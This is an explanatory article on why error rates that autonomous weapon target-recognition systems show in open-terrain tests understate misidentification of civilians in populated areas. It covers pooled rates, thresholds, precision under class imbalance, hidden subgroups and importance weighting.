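# Testing autonomous systems for use among civilians: why results from open terrain do not carry over

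## What is tested, and which errors reach civilians

An autonomous weapon system, once switched on, can select and attack a target without further human action. Some are decades old, such as the guns that warships use against incoming missiles. Newer ones use machine learning to recognise vehicles and people in camera images. Before using such a weapon, a military has to find out how often it misidentifies things, and the measured error rate depends heavily on where the test takes place. A system that makes almost no mistakes on an empty range may make many in a town, where they can harm civilians.

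Suppose a drone that searches for military vehicles and armed people is tested over an empty plain. It could mistake rocks, bushes or the odd shed for a target, and a mistake would waste a munition. The same drone, with the same camera and software, then flies over a market town with delivery vans, farm machinery, people under awnings, people carrying poles and tools, and a guard with a rifle outside a bank. The count of mistakes from the first flight doesn't show how the software handles the guard, because there was no guard on the plain.

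The two flights differ in operating context, meaning the place, people, light, weather, sensors, task and opposition involved in using a system. Makers of automated road vehicles use a related term, operational design domain, for the conditions in which they declare a vehicle fit to operate. A test set is the collection of labelled cases or staged situations on which testers measure performance. They keep it separate from the training data because software can do well on examples from its training and still fail on new ones. A distribution shift is a difference between the cases in the test set and those that arise in use.

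*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) draws a similar contrast from infantry experience. Ramos argues that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, over open ocean or in structured airspace, but that in a street, a figure at a second-storey window could be hanging laundry or preparing to fire. Ramos attributes the difficulty to a lack of judgement that more data will not fix. The essay offers no measurements to support this, and it opens with a human error. In Afghanistan in 2009, Ramos authorised fire after consistent reports from radio intercepts, snipers with high-power scopes and a machine-gun team. The fire went to the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. People also make this kind of mistake, so choosing between a person and a machine requires comparing how often each errs, where, and who is harmed.

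### From sensor to action

Between the scene and the strike there are five steps:

1. A sensor, such as a camera, a thermal imager or a radar, records the scene.
2. Detection software marks the parts of the recording where there seems to be a person or a vehicle.
3. Classification software gives each marked object a label ("armoured vehicle", "van", "armed person") and usually a score for how well the label fits.
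4. A rule or a person decides what to do about the labelled object: attack, wait, look again, leave it alone.
5. The weapon acts.

Errors at one step of this chain carry through to later steps. If the detector does not mark a child behind a wall, no later step can take the child into account. According to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), an autonomous weapon applies force when sensor readings fit a generalised "target profile", such as the shape, heat or speed of a type of military vehicle. The person who activates the weapon therefore cannot know in advance exactly whom or what it will strike, or when. An autonomous weapon does not need artificial intelligence, and the ICRC counts mines as crude examples.

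Three informal terms describe how much control a person has over an autonomous weapon. With a human "in the loop", the weapon fires only after an operator has chosen or approved the target. With a human "on the loop", the weapon acts by itself while an operator watches and can stop it. With a human "out of the loop", nobody intervenes after activation. Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina (2026) describe these terms as a common approach in *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS*, a set of fictional war scenarios from the UN's disarmament research institute, but note that no formal scale of control exists.

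The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a directive that binds the US armed forces, calls a weapon system autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further input from an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but a model of tank does not. So a drone is semi-autonomous when an operator sends it to hit three tanks she has seen on a road, but the same drone is autonomous when she sends it to hit any tank of that model in the valley.

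Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul, They Need an Update* roughly equates the semi-autonomous category with a human in the loop. The nearest equivalent of a human on the loop is the "operator-supervised" weapon, an autonomous weapon that an operator can override. One machine can move between these categories. The US arms maker Anduril markets its Altius drone as capable of a whole mission under supervision, yet its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final call on each target. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days. No revised text seems to be public yet, so the definitions here are those of 2023.

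Software that only advises a human falls outside these definitions, but it can make the same recognition errors. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* is a fictional account of how such an error could get past human review. An army's software scores residents from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to belong to the enemy and classes anyone who scores seven or above as a member. A man scores seven. An analyst has three minutes to review the evidence, skips part of it and confirms the label. The story doesn't show how often this happens, though Airwars says the technology in it is in use today. Testing the software together with a hurried analyst would give a closer measure of the errors that reach civilians than testing the software alone.

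### Populated and contested places

A place is populated if civilians live, work or move about within reach of the weapon. It is contested if an opponent tries to hide, deceive, or degrade sensors and communications. A place can be either one without the other. A market town far behind the front, where nobody is jamming anything, is populated but uncontested. A desert where two tank forces are fighting with decoys and jammers is contested, though there may be no civilians for miles.

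Some existing test tools already treat the two separately. Persi Paoli and colleagues list civilian presence and communications degradation as different variables, which users can set to a favourable, an adverse or an uncertain state. *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026), a simulated benchmark for autonomous systems, varies the density of bystanders and the quality of the satellite navigation signal, among other things. It grades difficulty from 1 to 5, with finding an object in an open field on a clear day as an example of a 1 and finding it among clutter on a rainy day as an example of a 5. Rain and clutter make the task harder without an opponent, so a system that passes at level 5 in that example has still not been tested against deception.

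In war the two properties often occur together, because armed forces defend towns and hide in them. AI Frontiers' *How AI Is Eroding the Norms of War* describes troops in Ukraine who put on civilian clothes to evade detection by drones. This also endangers real civilians, who may be mistaken for disguised troops. Most drones depend on a continuous radio link to an operator, and CSIS points out that most become useless when electronic warfare cuts it. Developers therefore have a reason to build drones that can recognize targets and make decisions on board. An enemy's countermeasures may thus degrade the drone's images and also lead to the removal of the operator who would have checked them.

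So far, much of the protection civilians have had from autonomous weapons has come from the choice of where to use them. According to the ICRC, militaries use most autonomous weapons only where civilians are absent or kept out by barriers. A reported test near Bakhmut in Ukraine is an extreme case. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), relaying a story from New Scientist, reports that a Ukrainian manufacturer confirmed that ten autonomous quadcopters flew toward the front line about two years earlier with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and that they killed two Russian soldiers. Those instructions did not distinguish soldiers from civilians, so civilians were safe only if they were absent. The result therefore does not support using the same drones over a town.

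### Three errors

Two of the errors in the table can kill civilians. The third mostly costs the attacker.

| Error | What happens | Harm that follows |
|---|---|---|
| Target false positive | The system labels a civilian, or another non-target, as a target | An attack aimed at a person or object that is not a lawful target |
| Missed civilian | A civilian is present and the system does not detect them | An attack on a real target nearby kills somebody whom nobody had counted |
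| Civilian false alarm | The system reports a civilian where there is none, or where the person is a combatant | A lawful attack comes late or not at all, and operators may learn to ignore the warnings |

The phrase "false positive in civilian detection" is ambiguous because a "positive" is whatever a detector is built to find. In a civilian detector, a false positive might be a coat on a hook classified as a shopper, while in a target detector it might be a shopper classified as a gunman. Two teams could therefore both report a false positive rate of 2% and mean opposite errors. Here "false positive" on its own always means a target false positive, which is a non-target classified as a target. The false positive rate is the number of target false positives divided by the number of non-targets in the test set.

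A system can also harm civilians by failing to detect them. The law of armed conflict forbids an attack if the civilian harm that the attacker expects would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. If the sensors miss a family next to a truck, that calculation leaves out the harm to them, even if the software was right about the truck. In US terms, both errors can lead to an "unintended engagement", which the Department of Defense defines broadly enough to cover force against the wrong people and unacceptable harm to those around the right target.

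### Moving the threshold

Classification software usually produces a score, which the system treats as a yes if it is at or above a decision threshold. Diller and colleagues give an example in which a drone has to spot vehicles from the air. A detection counts only if its confidence is above 0.35, and the drone passes the trial if it has such a detection in half of the camera frames in which the vehicle is in view. Both numbers are choices, and a rule of this kind suits a parked truck better than a person who crosses an alley in two seconds.

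Suppose the drone over the market town has five fighters and five civilians in view (all numbers here are invented). The software gives the fighters target scores of 0.95, 0.88, 0.74, 0.61 and 0.42. It gives the civilians 0.81 (a farmer with a long hoe), 0.66 (the bank guard), 0.45, 0.30 and 0.12, and it labels everyone who scores below the threshold a civilian.

| Threshold | Fighters labelled as targets | Civilians labelled as targets | Fighters reported as civilians |
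|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.70 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.85 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

At a threshold of 0.50, the false positive rate is two out of five, or 40%. Precision, the share of objects labelled as targets that really are targets, is four out of six, or 67%. At 0.85, no civilian is wrongly labelled a target, but three of the five fighters are missed, and some of them may shoot at soldiers or other civilians. No threshold in the table classifies everyone correctly, because the two groups' scores overlap. Reducing one kind of error without increasing the other requires something that separates the scores, such as a better sensor, a longer look or information from elsewhere. Over the plain, where the non-targets are rocks with scores below 0.10, a threshold of 0.40 catches every fighter with no errors, so a tester there would see no reason to choose a higher one.

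The software that detects people has its own threshold, and the cautious choice there is a low setting, whereas for labelling targets it is a high one. A high detection threshold misses more civilians because it leaves out people in shadow or half behind a wall. A low one finds them but also reports mannequins and coats. With either threshold, the cautious setting makes the system report more civilians where there are none. Testers also need to try the two thresholds together, because a low detection threshold passes more doubtful objects to the classifier, which may label some of them as targets.

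Whoever sets the threshold decides, knowingly or not, how many missed fighters are acceptable to spare one civilian, which is a moral and legal question. In the Airwars story, a threshold of eight instead of seven would have left the man classified as a civilian on the same evidence.

### Civilian status and appearance

All of this assumes that someone knows who the civilians are. International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, treats roughly everyone outside the armed forces and organised armed groups as a civilian. It protects civilians from attack except while they take a direct part in hostilities. A camera records only shape, colour, heat and movement, which can be good or bad clues to a person's legal status.

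The farmer with the hoe is a hard negative, a non-target that resembles a target. The software has misidentified an object, and sharper images or more training examples of farm tools could well help. Ramos's view that data is not the problem therefore seems too strong in this case.

An armed guard outside a bank is hard to classify because a better camera will only confirm that he has a rifle. A guard who is there to stop robbers is a civilian, but one defending an army depot against enemy attack may be taking a direct part in hostilities. The two scenes can look the same from above, so telling them apart requires knowing who employs the guard and for what.

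A fighter who surrenders is not a civilian, but the law forbids attacking him once he clearly shows that he is giving up. He wears the same uniform as a minute earlier, and his rifle may still lie at his feet. If the system labels him as a target, that is a target false positive, even though the label was correct when the drone first saw him. The ICRC stresses that a person's status and protection can change rapidly before a strike. A test on still photographs cannot show whether the system detects the change.

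The difference between a person's status and appearance also affects the test set. If the people who label the images have only the images to go on, they too will label the bank guard a fighter, and software that makes the same mistake will be scored as correct. Staged trials avoid this because the organisers assigned the roles and know which of the men with rifles is the guard.

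## How an open-field test set hides errors on civilians

Even if every label is correct, the false positive rate depends on which non-targets are in the test set, because mistaking a rock for a target counts the same as mistaking a person for one. Replacing the rocks with people can change the rate a great deal, even if the software is unchanged.

### One detector, two test sets

A hypothetical detector mistakes 0.1% of rocks, bushes and wrecks, and 20% of civilians, for targets. Testers try it on two sets of 1,000 non-targets. The error counts in the table are averages over many such tests, so some are fractions.

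| | Field set | Town set |
|---|---|---|
| Rocks, bushes and wrecks | 990 | 100 |
| Civilians | 10 | 900 |
| Rocks, bushes and wrecks labelled as targets | 0.99 | 0.1 |
| Civilians labelled as targets | 2 | 180 |
| Pooled false positive rate | 0.3% | 18% |

The pooled rate is sixty times higher in the town, yet the detector treats each rock and each civilian exactly as it did in the field. The pooled rate is a weighted average:

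pooled rate = (share of easy objects × 0.1%) + (share of civilians × 20%)

The weights depend on what the testers put in the test set, so they could report any error rate from 0.1% to 20% for this detector without falsifying any data. The rate can come out low even if nobody intends to mislead, because an empty range has plenty of rocks and hardly any people.

Collecting more open-field data doesn't reveal these errors. *Principles for Evaluation of AI/ML Model Performance and Robustness* (Brown, Curtis and Goodwin, 2021), a report from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory for the Pentagon, distinguishes random scatter from bias. A larger test set reduces the scatter, but a set with little variety can still bias the estimate in an unknown direction. Adding a million rocks to the test set would make the estimated error rate on rocks very precise, but it wouldn't measure the error rate on people. The report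 advises evaluators to measure performance on subsets of the test data as well, even when they don't know how common each condition will be in use.

The 0.3% figure is correct for a place where one non-target in a hundred is a civilian, and misleads only when someone applies it to a different place. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem with automated cars. Companies testing them in California had to report their mileage and their "disengagements", times when the automated driving cut out or a person took over. Each company chose its own roads and vehicles, so its disengagement rate depends on the roads as well as the software. A crash count without the miles driven is even harder to interpret.

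Leaked slides from the US National Security Agency show a detector doing worse when the non-targets changed. NSA's *SKYNET* describes software that searched phone records in Pakistan for people who behaved like known couriers. In early experiments its equal error rate was 10 to 20%, meaning it could be set to miss that share of couriers while flagging the same share of other people. When the analysts then used as non-targets only phones seen in Pakistan and never outside the Afghanistan–Pakistan region, they recorded performance as "much worse". Presumably couriers are harder to tell apart from other local people than from a more mixed group.

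The National Physical Laboratory tested a facial recognition algorithm that police forces across the UK were using to compare suspects' pictures with custody photographs. Quinn, writing for the technology site DIGIT, gives false match rates of 0.04% for white subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects. At those rates, the pooled rate would be about 0.5% for a test set that was 90% white, 5% Asian and 5% Black, and about 3.2% for one with equal thirds. The UK's data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, learned of the bias only in late 2025, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). The Home Office has since bought a replacement that it says has no statistically significant bias, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database.

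### A test set with no civilians

If the ten civilians in the field set are replaced with ten more rocks, the detector makes about one mistake in 1,000, and the pooled error rate falls to 0.1%. The civilian error rate is the number of civilians labelled as targets divided by the number of civilians tested. Here that is zero divided by zero, so the rate is undefined rather than zero.

If an open-field test set contains no civilians, a report can truthfully state that the system misidentified none, even if the system would label every civilian as a target. It would be more accurate to record its performance on civilians as "not tested". Even a test with ten civilians provides weak evidence, because a detector that misidentifies 20% of civilians would still get all ten right about one time in nine.

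"Wilderness Impact", a measure used in *Detecting the unknown in Object Detection* (2022), captures part of this gap. It divides a detector's precision on a test with only familiar kinds of object by its precision once unfamiliar kinds are added, then subtracts one. Zero means that the unfamiliar kinds did not lower precision. Suppose the invented detector finds 180 of 200 targets. With only the 990 easy objects as non-targets, its precision is 99.5%. Adding 900 civilians lowers that to about 50%, which gives a Wilderness Impact of about 1. Testers can compute this only if they include unfamiliar kinds of object in a test.

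Medicine has long had a similar problem. A blood test for cancer may separate patients with advanced disease from healthy volunteers very well, but do much worse in a clinic, where people have early disease or other illnesses. The healthy volunteers are easy negative cases, like the rocks in an open-field test set. The review *Liquid Biopsy and Nonendoscopic Biomarkers for Precision Early Detection of Esophageal Cancer* lists this difference in populations among the reasons promising tests fail in practice.

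According to *An ontological analysis of medical Bayesian indicators of performance*, the usual definition of a test's sensitivity, the share of sick people it catches, doesn't specify which population those people come from. Early theorists thought this didn't matter because they assumed sensitivity depended only on the disease. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) describes how sensitivity varies between settings. When doctors move a test to a population where the disease is rarer, it typically catches a smaller share of the sick but raises fewer false alarms among the healthy. In the invented town, targets are also rarer, but false alarms rise because the non-targets are harder to tell from targets. The medical rule of thumb would therefore mislead a drone tester, who has to find out what the new non-targets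 are like.

### Precision when targets are rare

Precision is the share of supposed targets that are real, which is what an operator who receives a list of them wants to know. Suppose the detector finds 90% of real targets in both the open field and a town. The field set contains 200 targets, so the detector finds 180 and adds about 3 false positives, for a precision of 180 out of 183, or 98%. The town contains 10 targets. The detector finds 9 of them but also flags 180 civilians as targets, for a precision of 9 out of 189, or about 5%.

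The town has fewer targets than the field, and its non-targets are harder to classify. Neither difference alone would bring precision close to 5%. With the field's non-targets and only 10 targets, precision would be 9 out of 12, or 75%. With the town's non-targets and 200 targets, it would be 180 out of 360, or 50%.

Williams (2020), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, gives the general formula:

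precision = T / (T + F / r)

Here T is the share of targets found, F is the false positive rate, and r is the number of targets divided by the number of non-targets. In the field r is 0.2, and in the town it is 0.01. As r shrinks, F / r grows and precision falls towards zero, unless F is zero. Testers who include too few non-targets therefore overestimate precision, as *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) warns.

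Even a small error rate can wrongly flag many people in a large population. In the test on the slides, the phone-record software flagged 0.18% of non-targets while missing half of the couriers. The NSA planned to scan about 55 million phone numbers. Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) calculates that this rate would flag about 99,000 people. If there were 1,000 real couriers among the people scanned (an invented number, as the true one is unknown), the software would find 500, and about one flagged person in 200 would be a courier. At the lowest rate in the slides, 0.008%, it would still wrongly flag about 4,400 people. The software also flagged Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, whose reporting often took him to conflict areas. These figures don't show how many flags led to any action.

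Precision can also stay high when the people sought are rare. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, reports that 2,067 of 2,077 alerts from the Metropolitan Police's live face-recognition cameras in 2024–25 were correct. The ten wrong alerts are about 0.5% of the total. The same briefing gives a false positive rate of 0.0003%, which would fit a denominator of roughly three million scanned faces. Both percentages are accurate, but they differ by a factor of more than a thousand, so a reader who sees only one needs to know what it is a percentage of.

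### What common detection scores leave out

Developers of detection software mostly report recall, false positives per image and average precision.

Recall is the share of real targets found, the same quantity as T above. Non-targets don't affect it, so a detector that labels everyone in the market as a target has a recall of 100%.

False positives per image is the number of false detections divided by the number of images, so adding images without people can lower it. If the town's 900 civilians appear in 100 images and the hypothetical detector labels 180 of them as targets, it makes 1.8 errors per image. Adding 9,900 images of empty roofs lowers the figure to about 0.02, although the same 180 civilians are still labelled as targets. In video, one misidentified shopper may count once or thirty times, depending on how many frames she appears in.

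Average precision scores a detector that draws labelled boxes around objects. A box usually counts as correct if it has the right label and overlaps the object's true box enough. *VISLIX* (2025) describes the usual overlap test, which divides the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover and requires a result above 0.5. Testers then rank all the detector's boxes by confidence, lower the confidence threshold step by step, record precision and recall at each step, and average the precision over the whole range of recall. Researchers often average the result again over all object classes.

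Average precision depends only on how a detector ranks its detections, so it stays the same if every score is halved. A deployed system reports only detections that score above a fixed threshold, so the size of the scores matters too. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared four detectors meant to help drones find missing people in forests in *Query-Composition Sensitivity of Open-Vocabulary Detectors in Under-Canopy Search and Rescue*. Before any extra training, the detectors' average precision for people lay between 54 and 58 out of 100, close enough to make them seem interchangeable. The researchers then ran them on 4,400 forest pictures with nobody in them, at a threshold of 0.25. One detector reported no people in any picture. Two reported people in 27% and 43% of the pictures, and the fourth reported people in every picture, with about 21 false boxes in each.

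The detector that raised no false alarms isn't necessarily the best of the four. A detector that gives low scores to everything also raises none, and it may miss people at that threshold.

Many of the false alarms fell on things that resemble part of a person. Most of the pictures showed clothes, bags, shoes or other belongings on the forest floor. When Kim and colleagues prompted one detector, GroundingDINO, to find only people, 74% of its false boxes lay on such objects. A test in a forest without them would have missed those errors. The choice of non-targets matters in the same way when a system must tell fighters from civilians, although these errors were only in finding people.

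Averages can also hide missed people. *LFA* (2026), a paper on automated driving, points out that averaging over classes can mask individual missed objects, so it marks a whole frame as an error if the detector misses even one object. A frame with an overlooked pedestrian then counts as a failure however many parked cars the detector found, which reflects the harm of missing civilians more closely than an average does.

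### Thresholds tuned on the field

The open-field test set does more harm if testers also use it to choose the decision threshold, because the weapon then uses that threshold in service. Suppose the detector in the invented example has a stricter setting that finds 60% of targets instead of 90% and labels 2% of civilians as targets instead of 20%.

In the field, the strict setting loses 60 of the 200 targets and spares about two civilians, so most testers would reject it. In the town, it loses 3 of the 10 targets and spares 162 civilians. Rejecting it is reasonable given the field results, but this leaves the drone with the wrong setting for the town, and its test scores give no one a reason to change it.

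An experiment on medical images found that thresholds tuned on one mix of classes may not suit another. Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, trained networks on 30 classification tasks, including X-rays and microscope images. For the 24 two-class tasks, they tuned thresholds on sets with equal numbers of each class, then made one class up to ten times as common as the other. The images of each class came from the same source throughout, so the change in proportions was enough to stop the thresholds from giving the best results. Moving a system from open terrain to a populated area also changes what the non-targets look like, because they are now people instead of rocks.

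Godau and colleagues also read 53 research works that used the same data. Roughly three quarters did not report how they turned scores into decisions, and only one mentioned readjusting the scores.

Users have their own views about thresholds and which mistakes they can accept. According to Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, British police forces successfully lobbied to use a face-search system with known biases because a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. Losing a lead affects the police directly, whereas a false match mostly harms somebody else.

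### Subgroups inside the average

The 20% error rate on civilians may itself be an average. Suppose the detector labels 5% of people with empty hands as targets and 80% of people carrying long tools. In a town where one civilian in five carries such a tool, the overall error rate is 20%. In a village at harvest, where half of civilians do, it is 42.5%. A tester who reports civilians separately from rocks, but gives only the 20% figure, still hides the 80% error rate on people carrying long tools, such as farmers.

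An average error rate for civilians could also hide errors on aid workers. They often travel in organised convoys and armoured vehicles, work from guarded compounds and use radios heavily, as Just Security notes in an article on protected emblems. Each of these habits makes them resemble a military unit. They are also few, so even a very high error rate on aid convoys would barely change the average.

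Medical researchers call this problem hidden stratification. It occurs when a class contains distinct subgroups that nobody has labelled, and the overall score conceals poor performance on some of them. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes a case in software that looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Its performance was measured by AUC, the probability that the software gives a random patient with a collapsed lung a higher score than a random patient without the condition, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The overall AUC was 0.87, but it was 0.94 for patients who already had a chest drain, the standard treatment, and 0.77 for those who did not.

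About 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had drains, so the software's average score mostly reflected patients doctors had already treated. The software was weakest on the untreated patients, whose lives were at risk. It had apparently learned to rely on the drain, which is easy to see but doesn't show who still needs help. A target detector could fail the same way if most of its training pictures of enemy vehicles also showed, for example, tracks in open sand.

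The same researchers studied software for detecting hip fractures. It caught 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones. Subtle fractures made up 38 of the 643, too few to lower the average much. The software's errors here are missed fractures, whereas the farmers are non-targets mistaken for targets, but in both cases the average hides errors on a small group.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried three ways of finding such groups. A specialist can list the subgroups in advance and label them in the test set, but this works only for subgroups she thinks of. She can also look for a pattern in the errors, which is how the problem with chest drains was discovered. Or an algorithm can sort the cases into clusters and compare their error rates. On the chest X-rays, 17% of the images in the high-error cluster showed drains, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster, so the method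 detected the problem. On a set of bone and joint X-rays, it barely separated the known subgroups. All three methods need examples of the failing group in the test set, so they could not reveal errors on farmers if the test images showed only an empty plain.

Later work confirms that the gap varies a lot. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* advises marking subgroups in the test set, because the larger ones dominate any overall score, and cites differences of more than 20%. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* reports a 43% gap between two age groups in how often software missed a retinal disease, but only a 3% gap between the sexes. For skin images, the gaps by age and sex were below 2%. Dividing the cases by the wrong attribute can therefore hide a gap.

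Two papers from 2026 deal with attributes that nobody recorded. *Beyond Metadata* notes that the failures that matter to patients don't always match the information developers have. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* points to properties of the image signal itself, which no clinical log contains. Automatic clustering may miss these properties too, because networks learn during training to ignore such variation. For a drone, the equivalents might be video compression or haze on a lens. Reporting errors by subgroup is much better than reporting one pooled rate, but it may still leave out the worst subgroup.

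### Precision and balanced scores as a remedy

Reporting precision does not fix an open-field test, because precision is 98% in the field and only 5% in the town. Some would recommend precision, or a single score that corrects for the imbalance, as the cure for unequal classes, and precision measured in the town does reveal the poor result.

Precision also depends on the number of targets. If the town had 2,000 targets instead of 10, the detector would find 1,800 of them. Its precision would rise from 5% to 91%, but it would still label 180 civilians as targets.

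Balanced scores are meant to remove that dependence. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of targets labelled correctly and the share of non-targets labelled correctly. *Master your Metrics with Calibration* (2019) proposes recalculating precision as if every test set had the same proportion of targets. The invented detector's scores on these measures are below.

| Score | Field set | Town set |
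|---|---|---|
| Precision | 98% | 5% |
| Precision recalculated for equal numbers of targets and non-targets | 99.7% | 83% |
| Balanced accuracy | 95% | 86% |
| Share of civilians labelled as targets | 20% | 20% |

In the experiments of Godau and colleagues, balanced accuracy held steady while plain accuracy shifted by as much as 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1. This stability is an advantage, but it depends on each class looking the same in both places, and here "non-target" means rocks in open terrain and people in the town. Both corrected scores also make the town result look respectable, since 86% sounds high even though the system labels one civilian in five as a target.

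Adjusting the field's precision for the scarcity of targets in the town has the same problem. The calculation still uses the field's false positive rate of 0.3%, so Williams's formula gives a precision of 75% for the town, when the true figure is 5%.

A better candidate is expected cost, which Godau and colleagues recommend. It assigns a cost to each kind of mistake, multiplies it by how often that mistake happens and how common the class is, and adds up the results. If civilians form a class of their own, with a high cost for labelling one as a target, the score can reflect the danger in the town. Setting that cost raises the same moral and legal question as setting a threshold. Testers also need the error rate on civilians to calculate the score, so the test set still has to include civilians.

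## When an error rate can be carried from one setting to another

"It worked in open terrain, so it will work among civilians" looks like a single step, but it needs at least four premises:

1. The system errs at the same rate on each kind of case in both places. If it takes 20% of farmers with hoes for fighters on the range, it does the same in the town.
2. The tester knows the mix of cases in the town, such as the share of farmers, guards and vans.
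3. The labels mean the same thing. If every armed man on the range is a fighter, every armed man in the town is one too.
4. Opponents do not change their behaviour because of the system.

These premises are reasonable in many civilian uses of machine learning. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of a spam filter. People broadly agree on what counts as spam, so a filter trained on one group's email should help a new user whose email looks different. Armed forces can rely less on these premises. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Tactically Adaptable Robotic Autonomous Systems and Artificial Intelligence (RASAI) Capability* notes that the usual training method assumes the data represent the place of use. That assumption rarely holds in defence, because the data may be sparse, degraded or deliberately misleading.

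### Risk under two distributions

A distribution, for this purpose, is a list of the kinds of case in a place with the share of each. The risk of a system is its average loss under a distribution. If every error counts as 1 and every correct label as 0, the risk is simply the error rate. Write e(x) for the error rate on cases of kind x, and p(x) for the share of such cases:

risk in the field = sum over all kinds of p_field(x) × e(x)

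risk in the town = sum over all kinds of p_town(x) × e(x)

Both lines use the same e(x), which is the first premise. For the invented detector, the two risks are the pooled false positive rates. The rate was 0.3% in the field, where civilians made up 1% of the non-targets, and 18% in the town, where they made up 90%.

Whether e(x) stays the same depends on how finely the tester divides the cases. "Civilian" is too coarse, since the error rate may depend on features such as whether the person is carrying a long tool. *Robust Estimation of Loss-Based Measures of Model Performance under Covariate Shift* (2022) calls such features "prediction error modifiers". When they are more common in one population than in another, a result from the first is a biased estimate for the second. A constant error rate is more believable for "a farmer with a hoe, half under an awning, at dusk", but an open-field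 test may well contain no such farmer. Finer divisions therefore make the first premise safer but leave fewer test cases to support it.

### Importance weighting and overlap

If the premises hold, a tester can calculate the town risk from the field results. The method, importance weighting, multiplies each field result by

w(x) = p_town(x) / p_field(x)

The field share cancels out, so the weighted average over the field cases equals the risk in the town. In the invented example, each civilian gets a weight of 0.90 / 0.01 = 90, and each rock a weight of 0.10 / 0.99, or about 0.101. The two errors on civilians then count as 180 and the single error on a rock as 0.1. Dividing their sum by the 1,000 cases gives 18%, the correct rate for the town, without any flights over a town.

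The calculation has a condition, which statisticians call overlap: every kind of case that the system will meet in use could have occurred in the test. Otherwise p_field(x) is zero for some kind and the weight does not exist. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*, proved what follows in each case. With overlap, the weighted risk equals the true one. Without it, the weighted risk is too low for any classifier. (Their proof uses a loss that is always above zero. With a plain count of errors, the figure is too low whenever the system makes errors on the missing cases.)

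Suppose the field set is 1,000 rocks and no civilians, and rocks make up 10% of the town's non-targets. Each rock then gets a weight of 0.1, and the weighted error rate is 0.01%, while the true rate in the town is 18%. The weights should average 1, so an average of 0.1 is a sign that the field set leaves out most of the town's non-targets. Testers often rescale the weights to average 1, which removes this sign and raises the estimate only to 0.1%.

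Checking for overlap is difficult with real images. Fang and colleagues note that the standard tests for a difference between two data sets don't help, because they come out positive whenever the settings differ, whether or not they overlap. Their method divides a small labelled sample from the new setting into cases that resemble the old data and cases that do not, and uses the second group without weighting. In a toy problem with four squares of data, two of them covered by the old data, the method worked with only one labelled point from each square. Ordinary weighting failed completely in one version of the problem. However, the method needs labelled cases from the new setting, so using it for a weapon would require labelled examples of civilians from a town.

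In war, full overlap between the test setting and the setting of use may be unattainable. Breaking Defense (2020) quotes Biltgen, an industry speaker, who thought a war would almost certainly produce strange things nobody had seen before. Biltgen wondered whether developers should include more strange cases in their training data.

### Estimating the weights

The invented example gives the shares of rocks and civilians, but nobody has such figures for real images. *Robust Estimation of Loss-Based Measures of Model Performance under Covariate Shift* notes that analysts almost always have to estimate the weights with a statistical model. For example, *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) trains a second classifier to tell the two settings apart, and an image that looks like it came from the town gets a large weight. This method needs footage from the town but no labels on it.

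Reweighting can make an estimate worse when the two settings overlap little. *Mandoline* (2021) demonstrates this with 10,000 artificial cases for each of two settings. Every case in the second setting had an irrelevant extra feature that only a fraction of cases in the first had, as if every picture from the town were taken through a scratched lens. When that fraction was small, the classifier used for reweighting put very large weights on the few cases in the first setting that had the feature, and the reweighted estimate was worse than the plain average from the first setting.

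### How much ten civilians can tell

Even with perfect weights, the 18% estimate above is based on ten people, so each civilian the detector mislabels adds 9 percentage points. If the test were repeated many times, the detector would mislabel nobody in about one test in nine, giving an estimate close to zero. In about one test in eight it would mislabel four or more, giving an estimate of at least 36%.

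A common rule of thumb for this loss of information is the effective sample size:

effective size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The effective size of the field set is 1,000² / (10 × 90² + 990 × 0.101²), or 1,000,000 / 81,010, which is about 12. So the tester learns roughly as much about the town from the 1,000 weighted field cases as from 12 cases picked at random in the town. Adding rocks does not help, since with 10 civilians and 1,990 rocks the effective size is still about 12.

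Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, warn against trusting the formula too far, because its result never falls below 1, even if the estimate is worthless, and does not depend on what the tester wants to measure. In this example the formula does well, giving 12 cases where a direct calculation of the estimate's scatter gives about 11. It would mislead on a narrower question, such as the error rate for people with long tools. If only two of the ten civilians carried long tools, that error rate would depend on those two alone, whatever the formula gives for the whole set.

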